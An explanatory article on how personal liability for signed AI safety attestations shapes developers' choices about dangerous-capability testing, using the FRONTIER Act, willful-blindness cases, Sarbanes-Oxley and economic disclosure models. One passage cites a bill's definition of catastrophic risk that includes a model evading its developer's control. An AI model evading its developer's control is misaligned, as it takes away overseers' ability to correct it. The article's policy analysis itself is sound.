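# How personal legal liability for safety attestations shapes what developers choose to find out

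## What a safety attestation is and who answers for it

A safety attestation is a formal statement, usually signed, that something about a product's safety is true, such as that the maker tested it or complies with a rule. Legislatures that require attestations usually back them with a false-statement penalty, meaning a fine or criminal sanction for an untrue or misleading one. The penalty may apply to the company alone, or it may create personal liability, meaning that a named individual is legally responsible. American chief executives have been personally liable for certifying their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and lawmakers have considered the same approach for artificial intelligence. One draft of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certification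 of compliance under penalty of perjury.

Suppose such an officer must sign a statement that a new AI model poses no unacceptable risk. The company's engineers have run their usual tests and found nothing alarming, but nobody has tested whether the model can coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. That test would take three weeks. A good result would let the officer sign with more confidence, but a bad one would stop her from signing honestly and leave a document that a prosecutor could find. If she signs without the test, her statement may be false, but under many laws not knowing that is a defence. Such penalties could therefore lead developers to test more thoroughly or to avoid tests that might reveal a danger.

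The missing test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its performance with a threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, "catastrophic risk" starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The model must have materially contributed, for example by giving weapons help that is not otherwise public or by evading its developer's control. Developers publish their results in a system card, the document that reports the tests and safeguards for a model they release. A developer can say it tested for a capability after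 an afternoon's work or several months of it, and the difference matters a great deal because a model that fails when evaluators use a plain prompt may succeed once they add tools or extra training.

### Four duties

A law can require a company to test, keep records, disclose information, and make no false statements. A legislature can impose any one of these duties without the others, though people often confuse them. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes all four duties and applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

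- **Testing.** A large frontier developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework that covers how it assesses each model for catastrophic capabilities. This is a duty to investigate: a legal obligation to look for a risk, as distinct from an obligation to report one already known.
- **Records.** The developer would have to keep the full report of its yearly compliance audit for as long as a model stays in use, plus five years.
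- **Disclosure.** On releasing a model, it would have to publish each catastrophic-risk assessment conducted under the framework, with the results. It would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from the moment it learns enough to believe reasonably that one has occurred.
- **Truthfulness.** It could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the release report or convey a false impression there. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

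If the company committed to the test in its framework, the officer's decision not to run it breaches the duty to test. If the company made no such commitment, there is no result to record or publish, and no discovery to start the 72-hour clock. The officer also hasn't said anything inaccurate about the test, as long as the report doesn't imply that someone ran it. A law with only the duties to disclose and to be truthful would impose burdens based on what a company finds, but let the company decide how hard to look.

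### Who answers, and who pays

Under the FRONTIER bill's reporting provisions, the developer itself pays up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. An officer is personally liable only if a statute specifically covers officers or a general offence applies. One such offence, which applies to anyone, is the federal crime of knowingly and willfully giving a government agency a false statement or document.

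*United States v. Chogsom*, an appeal that Judge Daniel Manion (2019) decided for a federal appeals court in Chicago, shows how the law applies to bosses and staff. Nikolay Tantchev, who owned a trucking business, submitted customs papers that misdescribed containers holding stolen cars. He said that he had filled in the forms with what his customers told him. A jury convicted him over the false papers. It acquitted his worker, Batmagnai Chogsom, on that charge but convicted him of lying to a tax agent about the identity of a woman in a photograph. So an employee can be liable for what he personally tells the government. An engineer who passes a wrong figure up to the signer has told the government nothing, and a ban that binds only the developer does not apply to him.

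American courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. Once an employee has run a safety test, therefore, the company cannot claim not to know the result, but an officer who was never told it can.

The effect of a personal penalty depends on who finally pays it. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023) allows such a company to reimburse an officer's legal costs, settlements, judgments and fines when someone outside the company brings the case. The officer must have acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, must have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. A conviction does not by itself create a presumption that she failed to meet these conditions. The company may also insure her against liabilities that it could not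 lawfully reimburse. If it does so through a captive insurer, typically one that it owns, the policy must exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion applies only once a court has finally established the fraud, so an officer who settles normally remains covered.

Under these conditions, not knowing about a bad test result helps protect an officer's reimbursement as well as her defence, because she can more easily show good faith if she never saw the result than if she read it and signed anyway.

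*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) measured how well this kind of protection works for outside directors, the board members who do not work for the company. It concluded that directors with state-of-the-art policies face little risk of paying damages or legal expenses that neither the company nor an insurer covers, and that the main threats are lost time, aggravation and harm to reputation. The finding applies only in part to signing officers, because they are closer to the facts than outside directors and insurance cannot protect them from a prison sentence.

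Some lawmakers and regulators have written rules to make the penalised person bear the cost. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, forbids firms to pay the penalties it imposes on their staff, or to insure against them. The foreign-bribery provisions of the US Code (2011) forbid a company to pay an individual's fine "directly or indirectly". Insurers have not settled on how to treat AI. Explicit AI exclusions in directors' and officers' policies were still rare in July 2026, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). But Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that the insurer Berkley has applied an "absolute" exclusion, which removes cover for any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI.

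### What ignorance is worth to the signer

If the officer signs and the statement turns out to be false, whether she has broken the law depends on the state-of-mind requirement, which is what the accused must have known or intended for a penalty to apply. The *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute from the American Law Institute that many states have drawn on, contains the standard definitions. They are listed here from the hardest for a prosecutor to prove to the easiest.

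Under a **knowledge** standard, the officer is liable only if she knew the statement was false. Honest ignorance is a complete defence, even if she was lazy about finding out, so not running a test protects her most under this standard.

Under a **recklessness** standard, she is liable only if she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement was false, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Not knowing the test result no longer protects her if she knew there was a serious chance it would be bad, though she is still protected if she didn't know of that chance. The engineer's memo urging the test can now be used as evidence that she knew, so she has a reason to discourage warnings as well as tests.

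Under a negligence standard, a signer can be liable for a risk she didn't know about if her failure to see it was a gross departure from reasonable care. Her ignorance helps her only if a reasonable person in her place would also have missed the risk, so a record of careful testing is her best evidence. Securities law has a diligence defence, which clears a signer of liability if she proves that she investigated reasonably and had grounds to believe the statement.

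If the law does not require fault, the signer is liable for any false attestation, even if she didn't know it was false or had investigated diligently. Testing helps her only by lowering the chance that she signs something untrue, and she can also lower that chance by signing something vaguer.

If a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default. It allows liability without fault for minor violations and for statutes whose drafters plainly intended it.

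The wording of the attestation matters as much as the rung. "We ran the virus test" is a knowing falsehood if nobody ran it, but an officer without the test result can attest that "the model poses no unacceptable risk" without knowing whether that is false.

### Willful blindness

Courts have long recognised that when liability requires knowledge, people benefit from avoiding it. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reproduces it in full.

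The dispute was over a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version in the United States, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. Under the law in question, Pentalpha was liable only if it knew of the patent, and it argued that it had not known until SEB sued its American customer.

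Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, set two conditions for willful blindness. The defendant must believe it highly probable that the fact in question is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid finding out. He rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to avoid knowing. Pentalpha still lost. Alito could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to create deniability. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and that the standard could extend to every federal crime requiring knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that facts of this kind are better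 used as evidence that the defendant did know.

An officer who never commissions a test will often meet neither condition. She may put the chance of a bad result at one in ten, which is worth checking but is hardly a high probability, and not ordering a test is usually an omission rather than an act. Posner (2015) made this distinction for the same Chicago court in *United States v. Roberto Macias*. Macias had moved cash for a drug cartel and said he believed the money came from smuggling migrants, though he never asked. Posner ordered a new trial on the drug conspiracy charge because the trial judge should not have invited the jury to consider deliberate avoidance. Macias's lack of curiosity did not count as deliberate avoidance, though telling the cartel "I don't want to know" would have. The closest equivalents in an AI company would be an officer who orders staff to stop a test halfway,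 or one who hires an outside evaluator and withholds the worrying early results, much as Pentalpha did with its lawyer.

A duty to know can weaken this defence, and so can past practice. Posner allowed that a failure to ask can amount to evasion where the person has a duty to know, but Macias, a courier, had none. An officer whose job is to certify safety is in a weaker position than Macias. Alito cited an 1899 case in which the Court said that a bank officer who certified a cheque drawn against insufficient funds could not purposely keep himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money. Past practice mattered in Tantchev's appeal. Manion held that the jury could infer evasion because Tantchev never looked inside the containers, though he was careful about loads in the rest of his business. Manion called the evidence "very close". A jury could draw the same inference about a developer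 that runs the virus test on every model except the most worrying one.

The doctrine also varies between courts. Simons (2022) points out that neither the Model Penal Code nor *United States v. Heredia*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires proof of deliberate avoidance. Yet the Ninth Circuit's own guidance to trial judges, *Deliberate Ignorance*, quotes *Heredia* as requiring the jury instruction to include both suspicion and deliberate avoidance. The guidance also cites a case much closer to product safety than those involving fryers or cartels, in which the defendant knew that condominium ceilings very probably contained asbestos and avoided finding out.

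### How a developer might respond

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability creates a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is less optimistic. He argues that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover these risks, and that liability imposed only after harm is "in certain respects perverse". Both discuss liability for harm. A penalty for false statements depends more directly on what the developer knew and wrote, so developers can respond in ways other than testing more or less.

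One response is hedging, which means wording a finding so loosely, or with so many qualifications, that it can hardly be proved false. The law sometimes rewards this. Manion recounts *Bronston v. United States* (1973), in which a lawyer asked a company president whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The president answered that the company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true. The FRONTIER bill's ban on conveying a false impression would make such answers riskier. Another response is over-reporting, which means sending a regulator many uninformative reports to avoid blame for omitting one.

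| Response | Sign that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| More testing | Spending on tests and their range rise before signature, and some results delay or change a release |
| Less testing | Tests that the developer used to run, or runs on other models, stop, and computer logs show no runs |
| Fewer records | Logs or staff testimony show that a test took place, but no written analysis exists |
| Hedging | Internal findings stay specific while the published wording grows vaguer |
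| Over-reporting | The number of reports rises and the share that a regulator can act on falls |
| Concealment | Internal documents contradict the published account or contain bad results missing from it |

An outsider can see over-reporting in a regulator's files and can suspect hedging from the text of a system card. Less testing, fewer records and concealment are much harder to tell apart, because each can result in a system card that doesn't mention the virus test. So can an innocent change, such as replacing the test with a better one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing procedures for anyone to verify their safety claims. Telling these explanations apart takes logs, budgets, internal messages or sworn testimony, which outsiders mostly get through audits, lawsuits and leaks.

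## Economic models of testing under a disclosure penalty

Economists have studied a simpler version of the missing virus test, in which a seller who could disclose something says nothing and buyers must decide what to conclude. The classic answer is that they should take silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Since buyers assume the lowest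 number consistent with his statement, he does best to give the true number.

Economists use the term "unravelling" for what happens when readers assume the worst about a missing result, so that leaving it out gains nothing. If this worked for AI, readers would treat a system card that left out the virus test as if the model had failed it, and a law against lying would be enough to get developers to report the result.

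Grossman's argument covers facts that the seller already knows and that anyone can check cheaply after the sale. An AI developer, however, may not know whether its model is dangerous until it pays for a test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that must pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to cause. Buyers in the model cannot tell whether a silent firm tested, so a firm with bad results can stay silent and be taken for one that never tested.

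In one example, 80% of products have an expected harm of 4 and the rest have an expected harm of 6, for an average of 4.4. Half the firms test. Those that find 4 publish it, while those that find 6 stay silent, as do the untested firms. Buyers who reason correctly then expect a harm of 4.67 from a silent firm. This is slightly above the untested firms' average, but a firm that found 6 benefits because buyers believe its product is safer than it is.

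An untested firm would like to prove that it is hiding nothing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because a private auditor cannot establish what a firm does not know. They assume the government is better able to establish this, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

Silence protects a firm only if nobody can demand an answer. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out that if a buyer may ask whether the seller investigated and got bad news, and the seller must answer truthfully, the seller loses the right to stay silent. A regulator that demands a safety attestation asks much the same question and penalizes false answers, so a developer is protected only if it has no bad news to report.

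### What a test is worth to the firm

A firm runs a test only if it expects to gain more than the test costs. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when buyers believe the product's expected harm is h. Profit falls as h rises.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns π(h), whatever h turns out to be. An untested firm earns the profit that goes with average harm. Writing E for an average over all the possible results, the test is worth:

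E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

The value of testing is positive in Polinsky and Shavell's model because a firm that knows h can set a better price, but bad results reduce that value.

Under voluntary disclosure, buyers expect some level of harm, s, from a silent firm. If the result is better than s, the firm publishes it and earns π(h) instead of π(s). If it is worse, the firm says nothing and earns π(s), the same as if it had never tested. The test is worth:

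E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)]

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can hide a bad result and lose only the price of the test. It also gains more from disclosing a good result, because buyers assume that a silent firm's product is more harmful than average. Mandatory disclosure removes both advantages, so a test is worth less to the firm.

Whether this makes society worse off depends on how many firms stop testing. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples that differ only in how common the more harmful product is. In both, testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the others.

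| | 20% of products are the more harmful kind | 75% of products are the more harmful kind |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
| Value of a test, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Who tests, voluntary disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Firms with cheap tests |
| Who tests, mandatory disclosure | Firms with cheap tests | Nobody |
| Social welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |
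| Social welfare, mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |

In the first example, the same firms test under either rule, so mandatory disclosure is better because buyers see every result. In the second, mandatory disclosure lowers the value of a test to just below its cost, even for the firms that can test most cheaply, so no firm tests and buyers learn nothing. The examples show that either rule can be better, but not how often each is. Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple condition separating the two cases.

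The effect holds even when tests are free. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies tests that cost nothing, and later economists cite it for the same finding, that a duty to disclose weakens the incentive to test.

Some of the testing that a disclosure penalty deters may not be worth doing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that only gives its owner advance notice from information that someone can use to make the product more valuable. He concluded that sellers who are allowed to stay silent have too strong an incentive to investigate, and that society does better to make them disclose. Bar-Gill and Porat showed that this conclusion depends on the seller and the buyer starting out equally informed. Their example is a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and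 suspects that there is water under it. If she must disclose what a surveyor finds, she may skip the survey so that buyers assume her house is average. The owners with the most reason to investigate are then the ones who don't. A developer whose engineers already suspect that a model can help someone make a virus is in a similar position.

### Liability for the harm itself

So far the firm has not had to pay for any harm it causes, but Polinsky and Shavell also consider two rules under which it might. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care in making the product. Firms in their model therefore take reasonable care and never pay, so mandatory disclosure discourages testing just as it does without liability.

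Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so a bad test result does not put them off. The firm still gains from testing because it learns its future liability costs and can set its price accordingly. Having to disclose the result does not change its profit, so it does not change how much the firm tests. This matters for proposals to apply strict liability to AI, but it depends on full compensation. A developer that would go bankrupt after a catastrophe would not pay for all the harm, so it has less reason to find out how large the harm might be.

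### Stricter enforcement

Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms obey a disclosure rule. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, let firms break it and risk a fine. Their main example is drug trials. A test result can be good, bad or inconclusive, so a silent firm may not be hiding a bad one. When a firm is silent, an inspector examines the product. If he finds that it is harmful, he also learns whether the firm knew, and fines it if it did.

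A firm with a bad result has two options. It can disclose the result and earn nothing, or hide it and hope. It discloses if

ρF ≥ (1 − ρ)π

where ρ is the chance of detection, F is the fine, and π is the profit from a product about which the public has heard nothing either way. A large enough fine can therefore always stop firms from hiding bad results, however small the chance of detection. But while enforcement is too weak to do that, raising either the fine or the chance of detection makes firms less willing to test in the first place.

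Once the fine is high enough that firms disclose everything, raising it further has no effect, because nobody pays it. More inspection can still discourage testing. When an inspector examines an untested product and finds nothing wrong, the public trusts the product more, so the firm has less to gain from running its own test. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. The same effect makes hiding a bad result more profitable for a firm that escapes detection, so in some cases more inspection has to come with a larger fine.

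In an earlier draft of the article, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) gave an example in which a small increase in the fine stops a firm from testing. The most the firm can earn is 1, and the chance of detection is 2.5%. With a fine of 21, the firm tests and discloses 96% of its bad results. With a fine of 23, it would have to disclose all of them, and it stops testing. When the test costs about half as much, the firm tests and discloses everything at a fine of 23. Regulators might therefore do best to tolerate a little concealment where tests are expensive. Dahm and colleagues have not measured the effect in any real market.

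These fines punish a firm for hiding what it knows. A penalty for false claims can also fall on a firm that never tested its product. In *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014), each firm has a private estimate of its product's quality and can pay to find out for certain. The regulator can fine it only if the product turns out not to match the claim. Corts shows that society may be better off if firms with good prospects make "speculative claims" without paying for certainty, even though some of those claims will be false. In that case the best fine is limited, because an unlimited one would deter these claims. *False advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2018) likewise finds conditions under which the best policy permits some false claims.

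A developer's statement that its model is unlikely to help an amateur grow a virus could be useful even if the developer has not run a three-week test to check it. Faced with a heavy penalty, the developer could run the test, delete the statement, hedge it until it means very little, or surround it with so many other disclosures that readers miss it. Grossman warned that sellers who fear lawsuits under a broad disclosure law will disclose so much that buyers can no longer tell good products from bad. Janssen and Roy (2019) found in *Regulating Product Communication* that higher fines for lying may give competing firms a reason to disclose too much.

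### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the decision to test depends on what the law punishes. A developer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that its model has a dangerous capability. A test costs 1 and always gives the right answer. A clean result is worth 5, because customers and regulators trust the model more. Disclosing a dangerous result costs 30 in delays and lost business. If the developer doesn't test, it gains and loses nothing.

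| What the law punishes | Developer's best payoff if it tests | Payoff if it doesn't test | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing a bad result, expected penalty 5 | −1 + 4 − 1 = +2, by concealing | 0 | Tests, and conceals any danger |
| Concealing a bad result, expected penalty 50 | −1 + 4 − 6 = −3, by disclosing | 0 | Doesn't test |
| The same, plus a fine for attesting without a test, if the danger surfaces in a quarter of the cases where it exists | −3 | −0.05 × fine | Tests and discloses if the fine is above 60 |
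| The same, plus a fine for attesting without a test, if an inspector spots a missing test 90% of the time | −3 | −0.9 × fine | Tests and discloses if the fine is above about 3.3 |

At an expected penalty of 5, the developer tests in the hope of a clean result and hides a bad one, because it would rather risk the penalty than pay 30 to disclose. At 50, hiding a bad result costs more than disclosing it, so the developer doesn't test, because the expected cost of having to disclose outweighs the expected gain from a clean result.

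In this example, a penalty for concealment cannot produce honest testing, whatever its size. The developer stops testing once the expected penalty passes 15, but would prefer disclosure to concealment only once it passed 30. Even if the test were free, honest testing would be worth −2. If the reward for a clean result rose to 10, however, honest testing would be worth −1 + 8 − 6 = +1, and the penalty of 50 would work as intended. A penalty for concealment is therefore more likely to succeed where customers or regulators insist on seeing results.

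Whether the developer tests also depends on how dangerous it thinks the model is. With the original numbers and the penalty of 50, it tests only if it puts the chance of danger below about 11%. Like the homeowner who suspects water, it therefore avoids testing the models that most need it.

A fine for attesting without a test makes it more expensive to skip the test. The difference between 60 and 3.3 comes from how often the developer would pay. If the fine applies only when a danger is discovered, the model must be dangerous (a chance of 0.2) and someone must then find out (a chance of 0.25), so an untested attestation leads to a fine only 5% of the time. An inspector who checks whether the test was done catches most developers that skipped it, including those whose models are safe.

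Corts (2013), in *Prohibitions on False and Unsubstantiated Claims*, compared similar rules for advertising. He found that requiring firms to test before making a claim often leaves buyers better informed, and society better off, than banning only false claims. Dahm and colleagues also suggest fining firms that did not test. They expect this to make firms less reluctant to test, but leave the analysis to others.

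### When finding a flaw early pays

In the example, finding a danger only hurts the developer. In practice, a developer that finds one before release can often fix it and avoid an expensive incident. If early discovery is worth B, honest testing yields −3 + 0.2B, so the developer tests even without a fine once B exceeds 15, which is half the cost of disclosure.

B could be that large if an undiscovered danger would be likely to surface and do the developer serious damage. Suppose again that it surfaces a quarter of the time, and that finding it early prevents the whole loss. An incident that cost the developer more than 60 in lawsuits and lost customers would then make B greater than 15, which would have the same effect as the fine of 60. A smaller B still reduces the fine needed. If B is 10, honest testing is worth −1, and a fine of only about 1.1 is enough when an inspector spots 90% of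 missing tests.

A developer gains least from testing for harms that are hard to trace to a model or that fall mainly on strangers who cannot sue. It also gains little from finding a flaw it doesn't know how to fix. Bar-Gill and Porat find that the case for letting sellers stay silent is stronger when the extra investigation this encourages leads them to make improvements before the sale. A disclosure rule that deters a developer from testing also takes away its chance to make repairs.

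### What the models leave out

These models treat the firm as a single decision-maker, but a personal penalty falls on an officer whose interests differ from the company's. Suppose the officer decides whether to run the test and receives a tenth of the company's gains and losses, but pays any personal penalty in full, with no insurance or reimbursement. If the expected penalty of 5 for concealment falls on the company, testing and concealing is worth +0.2 to her, so she orders the test. If it falls on her, testing and concealing is worth 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and testing and disclosing is worth 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so she doesn't. A fine for attesting without a test also has more effect when it is personal. With the 90% inspector, a personal fine of about 0.33 is enough to make her test, a tenth of the fine the company would need. Personal liability could therefore strengthen the incentive to avoid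 testing or the incentive to test, depending on whether the law punishes concealment or attesting without a test.

The worked example also treats a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Most people are more cautious, especially if the loss is a prison sentence. Dahm and colleagues note in a 2017 draft that enforcement discourages testing even more when a firm is risk-averse, because testing is a gamble if the firm must disclose the result. But signing without a test is also a gamble if the law punishes it, so caution could make an officer either more or less likely to test.

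The economic models also omit professional norms. Engineers may run a test because they would be ashamed to release a model without it, regardless of the payoff to the company. Where such norms are strong, the economic models will predict less testing than occurs.

Finally, these models omit ambiguous test results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test reveals the exact level of harm, and Dahm and colleagues add only the possibility that it reveals nothing. A real dangerous-capability evaluation may produce a score near the threshold, which the developer can describe as reassuring or worrying. The developer also usually chooses the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) predicts that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests will tend to dominate.

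A legal duty to test solves only part of this problem. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame, but not for whether the smoke is toxic. The inspector in the worked example would find a weak virus test much harder to spot than a missing one.

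## Chief executives' signatures under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The results of economic models of reduced testing depend heavily on whether the law punishes hiding a bad result or attesting without a test. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act punishes both to some extent, and it applies to officers personally. Congress passed it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets.

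### What the executives sign

Two sections of the Act require a signature. Section 302, in the U.S. Code (2010), has each of the two officers certify the following:

| What the officer certifies | Limited to what the officer knows? |
|---|---|
| She has reviewed the report | No |
| The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and no omission that makes it misleading | Yes |
| The financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results | Yes |
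| The signing officers are responsible for internal controls, and designed them so that others in the company bring material information to them | No |
| They evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report, and the report gives their conclusions | No |
| They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls | No |
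| The report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation | No |

A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it.

The words "based on the officer's knowledge" apply only to the two statements about whether the report is true, so an officer who has honestly missed an error can make both. The statement that she evaluated the controls has no such qualifier, and if she didn't evaluate them, she almost certainly knows the statement is false. She also certifies that she set up ways for bad news to reach her, which makes it harder for her to say that nobody told her. But section 302 does not specify how thorough the evaluation must be.

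Section 906 adds a certificate, backed by criminal penalties, in which both officers state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If she does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define "willfully", which in criminal law usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Both levels of penalty require actual knowledge or willful blindness.

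A false section 302 certificate is a civil matter. Zito (2007), a New York corporate lawyer, writes in *SOX 302 Certifications* that the SEC can cite it as evidence that an officer is unfit to run or direct a public company.

### The tests behind the signature

Section 404, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires management to assess in each annual report whether the controls work, and the outside auditors of larger companies to attest to that assessment. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion on them. The auditor therefore does much the same job as the inspector in the worked example, who checks for missing tests.

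Management cannot call the controls effective if they have even one material weakness. When testing began, the auditing standard defined a material weakness as a deficiency that creates "more than a remote likelihood" that a material error will get through (quoted in Ge and McVay, 2005, *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*). A company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are correct. It might, for example, have too few trained accountants or let the same person handle cash and record it.

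Auditors began testing controls for financial years ending after 15 November 2004, at companies whose public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) was at least $75 million. Smaller companies must still assess their own controls.

### What a signature proves in court

Investors who sue over false accounts usually have to show that the executives meant to deceive them or were severely reckless. Their complaint must also state facts that support a strong inference of either. Many investors have argued that an executive's signature on false accounts is enough to support that inference, but courts have mostly disagreed.

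In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), investors accused a health company of channel stuffing, which means offering customers incentives to buy large quantities early to raise revenue briefly. As Zito recounts, a federal appeals court held that a signature suggests guilt only if the signer ignored "glaring accounting irregularities or other 'red flags'". The court reasoned that otherwise investors could show a guilty state of mind whenever a public company made an accounting error. Another federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 2007.

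A trial judge in Washington state considered the argument that Congress had passed the Act to stop executives from using a "head-in-the-sand" defence. He accepted that the certificate made it somewhat more reasonable to infer deliberate recklessness, but held that the stricter rules for investors' lawsuits prevailed. A few trial courts have let cases proceed where investors had evidence besides the certificates.

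These rulings protect officers from liability for honest mistakes. Like any recklessness standard, they also give officers a reason to discourage staff from raising red flags.

The SEC also did not pursue officers whose certificates were merely inaccurate. Zito reviewed the SEC's cases from the Act's first five years and found that it charged officers with false certification only when it also alleged fraud or serious accounting irregularities, such as backdated stock options. He called the certification charges "piling on" because older fraud laws already covered the conduct.

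Richard Scrushy, who founded the Alabama rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the criminal provision. Prosecutors said the company had inflated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later, in a civil suit with a lower standard of proof, an Alabama judge held him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

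The acquittal shows how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew, even when his subordinates testify that he knew it. It does not show that the certification offence is unworkable, because the jurors may simply have distrusted witnesses who hoped for lighter sentences.

### Certificates from lower managers

A chief executive cannot personally check the figures from every division, so many companies have lower managers sign their own certificates, called sub-certifications, though the Act doesn't require them. *One More Anniversary* (Lynn, 2022), a blog post by a former SEC official, explains that these help the executive in a criminal case because prosecutors must prove she knew the report was wrong, which is harder if her subordinates told her in writing that it was right. More specific certificates protect her better.

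Specific certificates could also improve the accounts, because a manager who must vouch for a particular figure has a reason to check it. Lynn recommends asking whether managers take the necessary steps before they sign or treat the certificate as a formality. However, section 302 applies only to the two top officers, and Zito found no case up to 2007 in which the SEC had based a section 302 charge on a false certificate from someone below them.

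He also describes a case in which such certificates failed. The SEC alleged that executives at Tenet, a hospital company, exploited a loophole in Medicare's extra payments for exceptionally sick patients in order to meet earnings targets. Tenet's gross revenues rose by 118% while its costs rose by 16.5%. Its shares lost about half their value, or $11.3 billion, when the strategy came to light, and the company paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. The accused executives had all signed internal certificates, but certificates are unlikely to stop a fraud if the people signing them are committing it.

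Signing a certificate may make the signer's colleagues less willing to report fraud. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) reports an experiment about an employee who learns that a superior has committed fraud. The experiment varied whether the superior had signed a certificate and whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its report with the SEC.

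Participants felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud, and were less willing to report it, when the superior had signed. Their weaker sense of responsibility partly explained their lower willingness. The timing of the discovery made no difference.

The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work. It also tested only a certificate signed by the wrongdoer. An employee who had to sign one herself might be more willing to speak up, since keeping quiet would mean signing a false statement.

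### What happened to companies that gave warning

If personal signatures and compulsory testing worked as Congress intended, companies with poor controls would report them before errors appeared in their accounts. Rice and Weber (2012) tested this in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* They studied companies that had material weaknesses when they published their accounts and later had to restate them (correct and republish them). Only 32.4% had reported a weakness at the time. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

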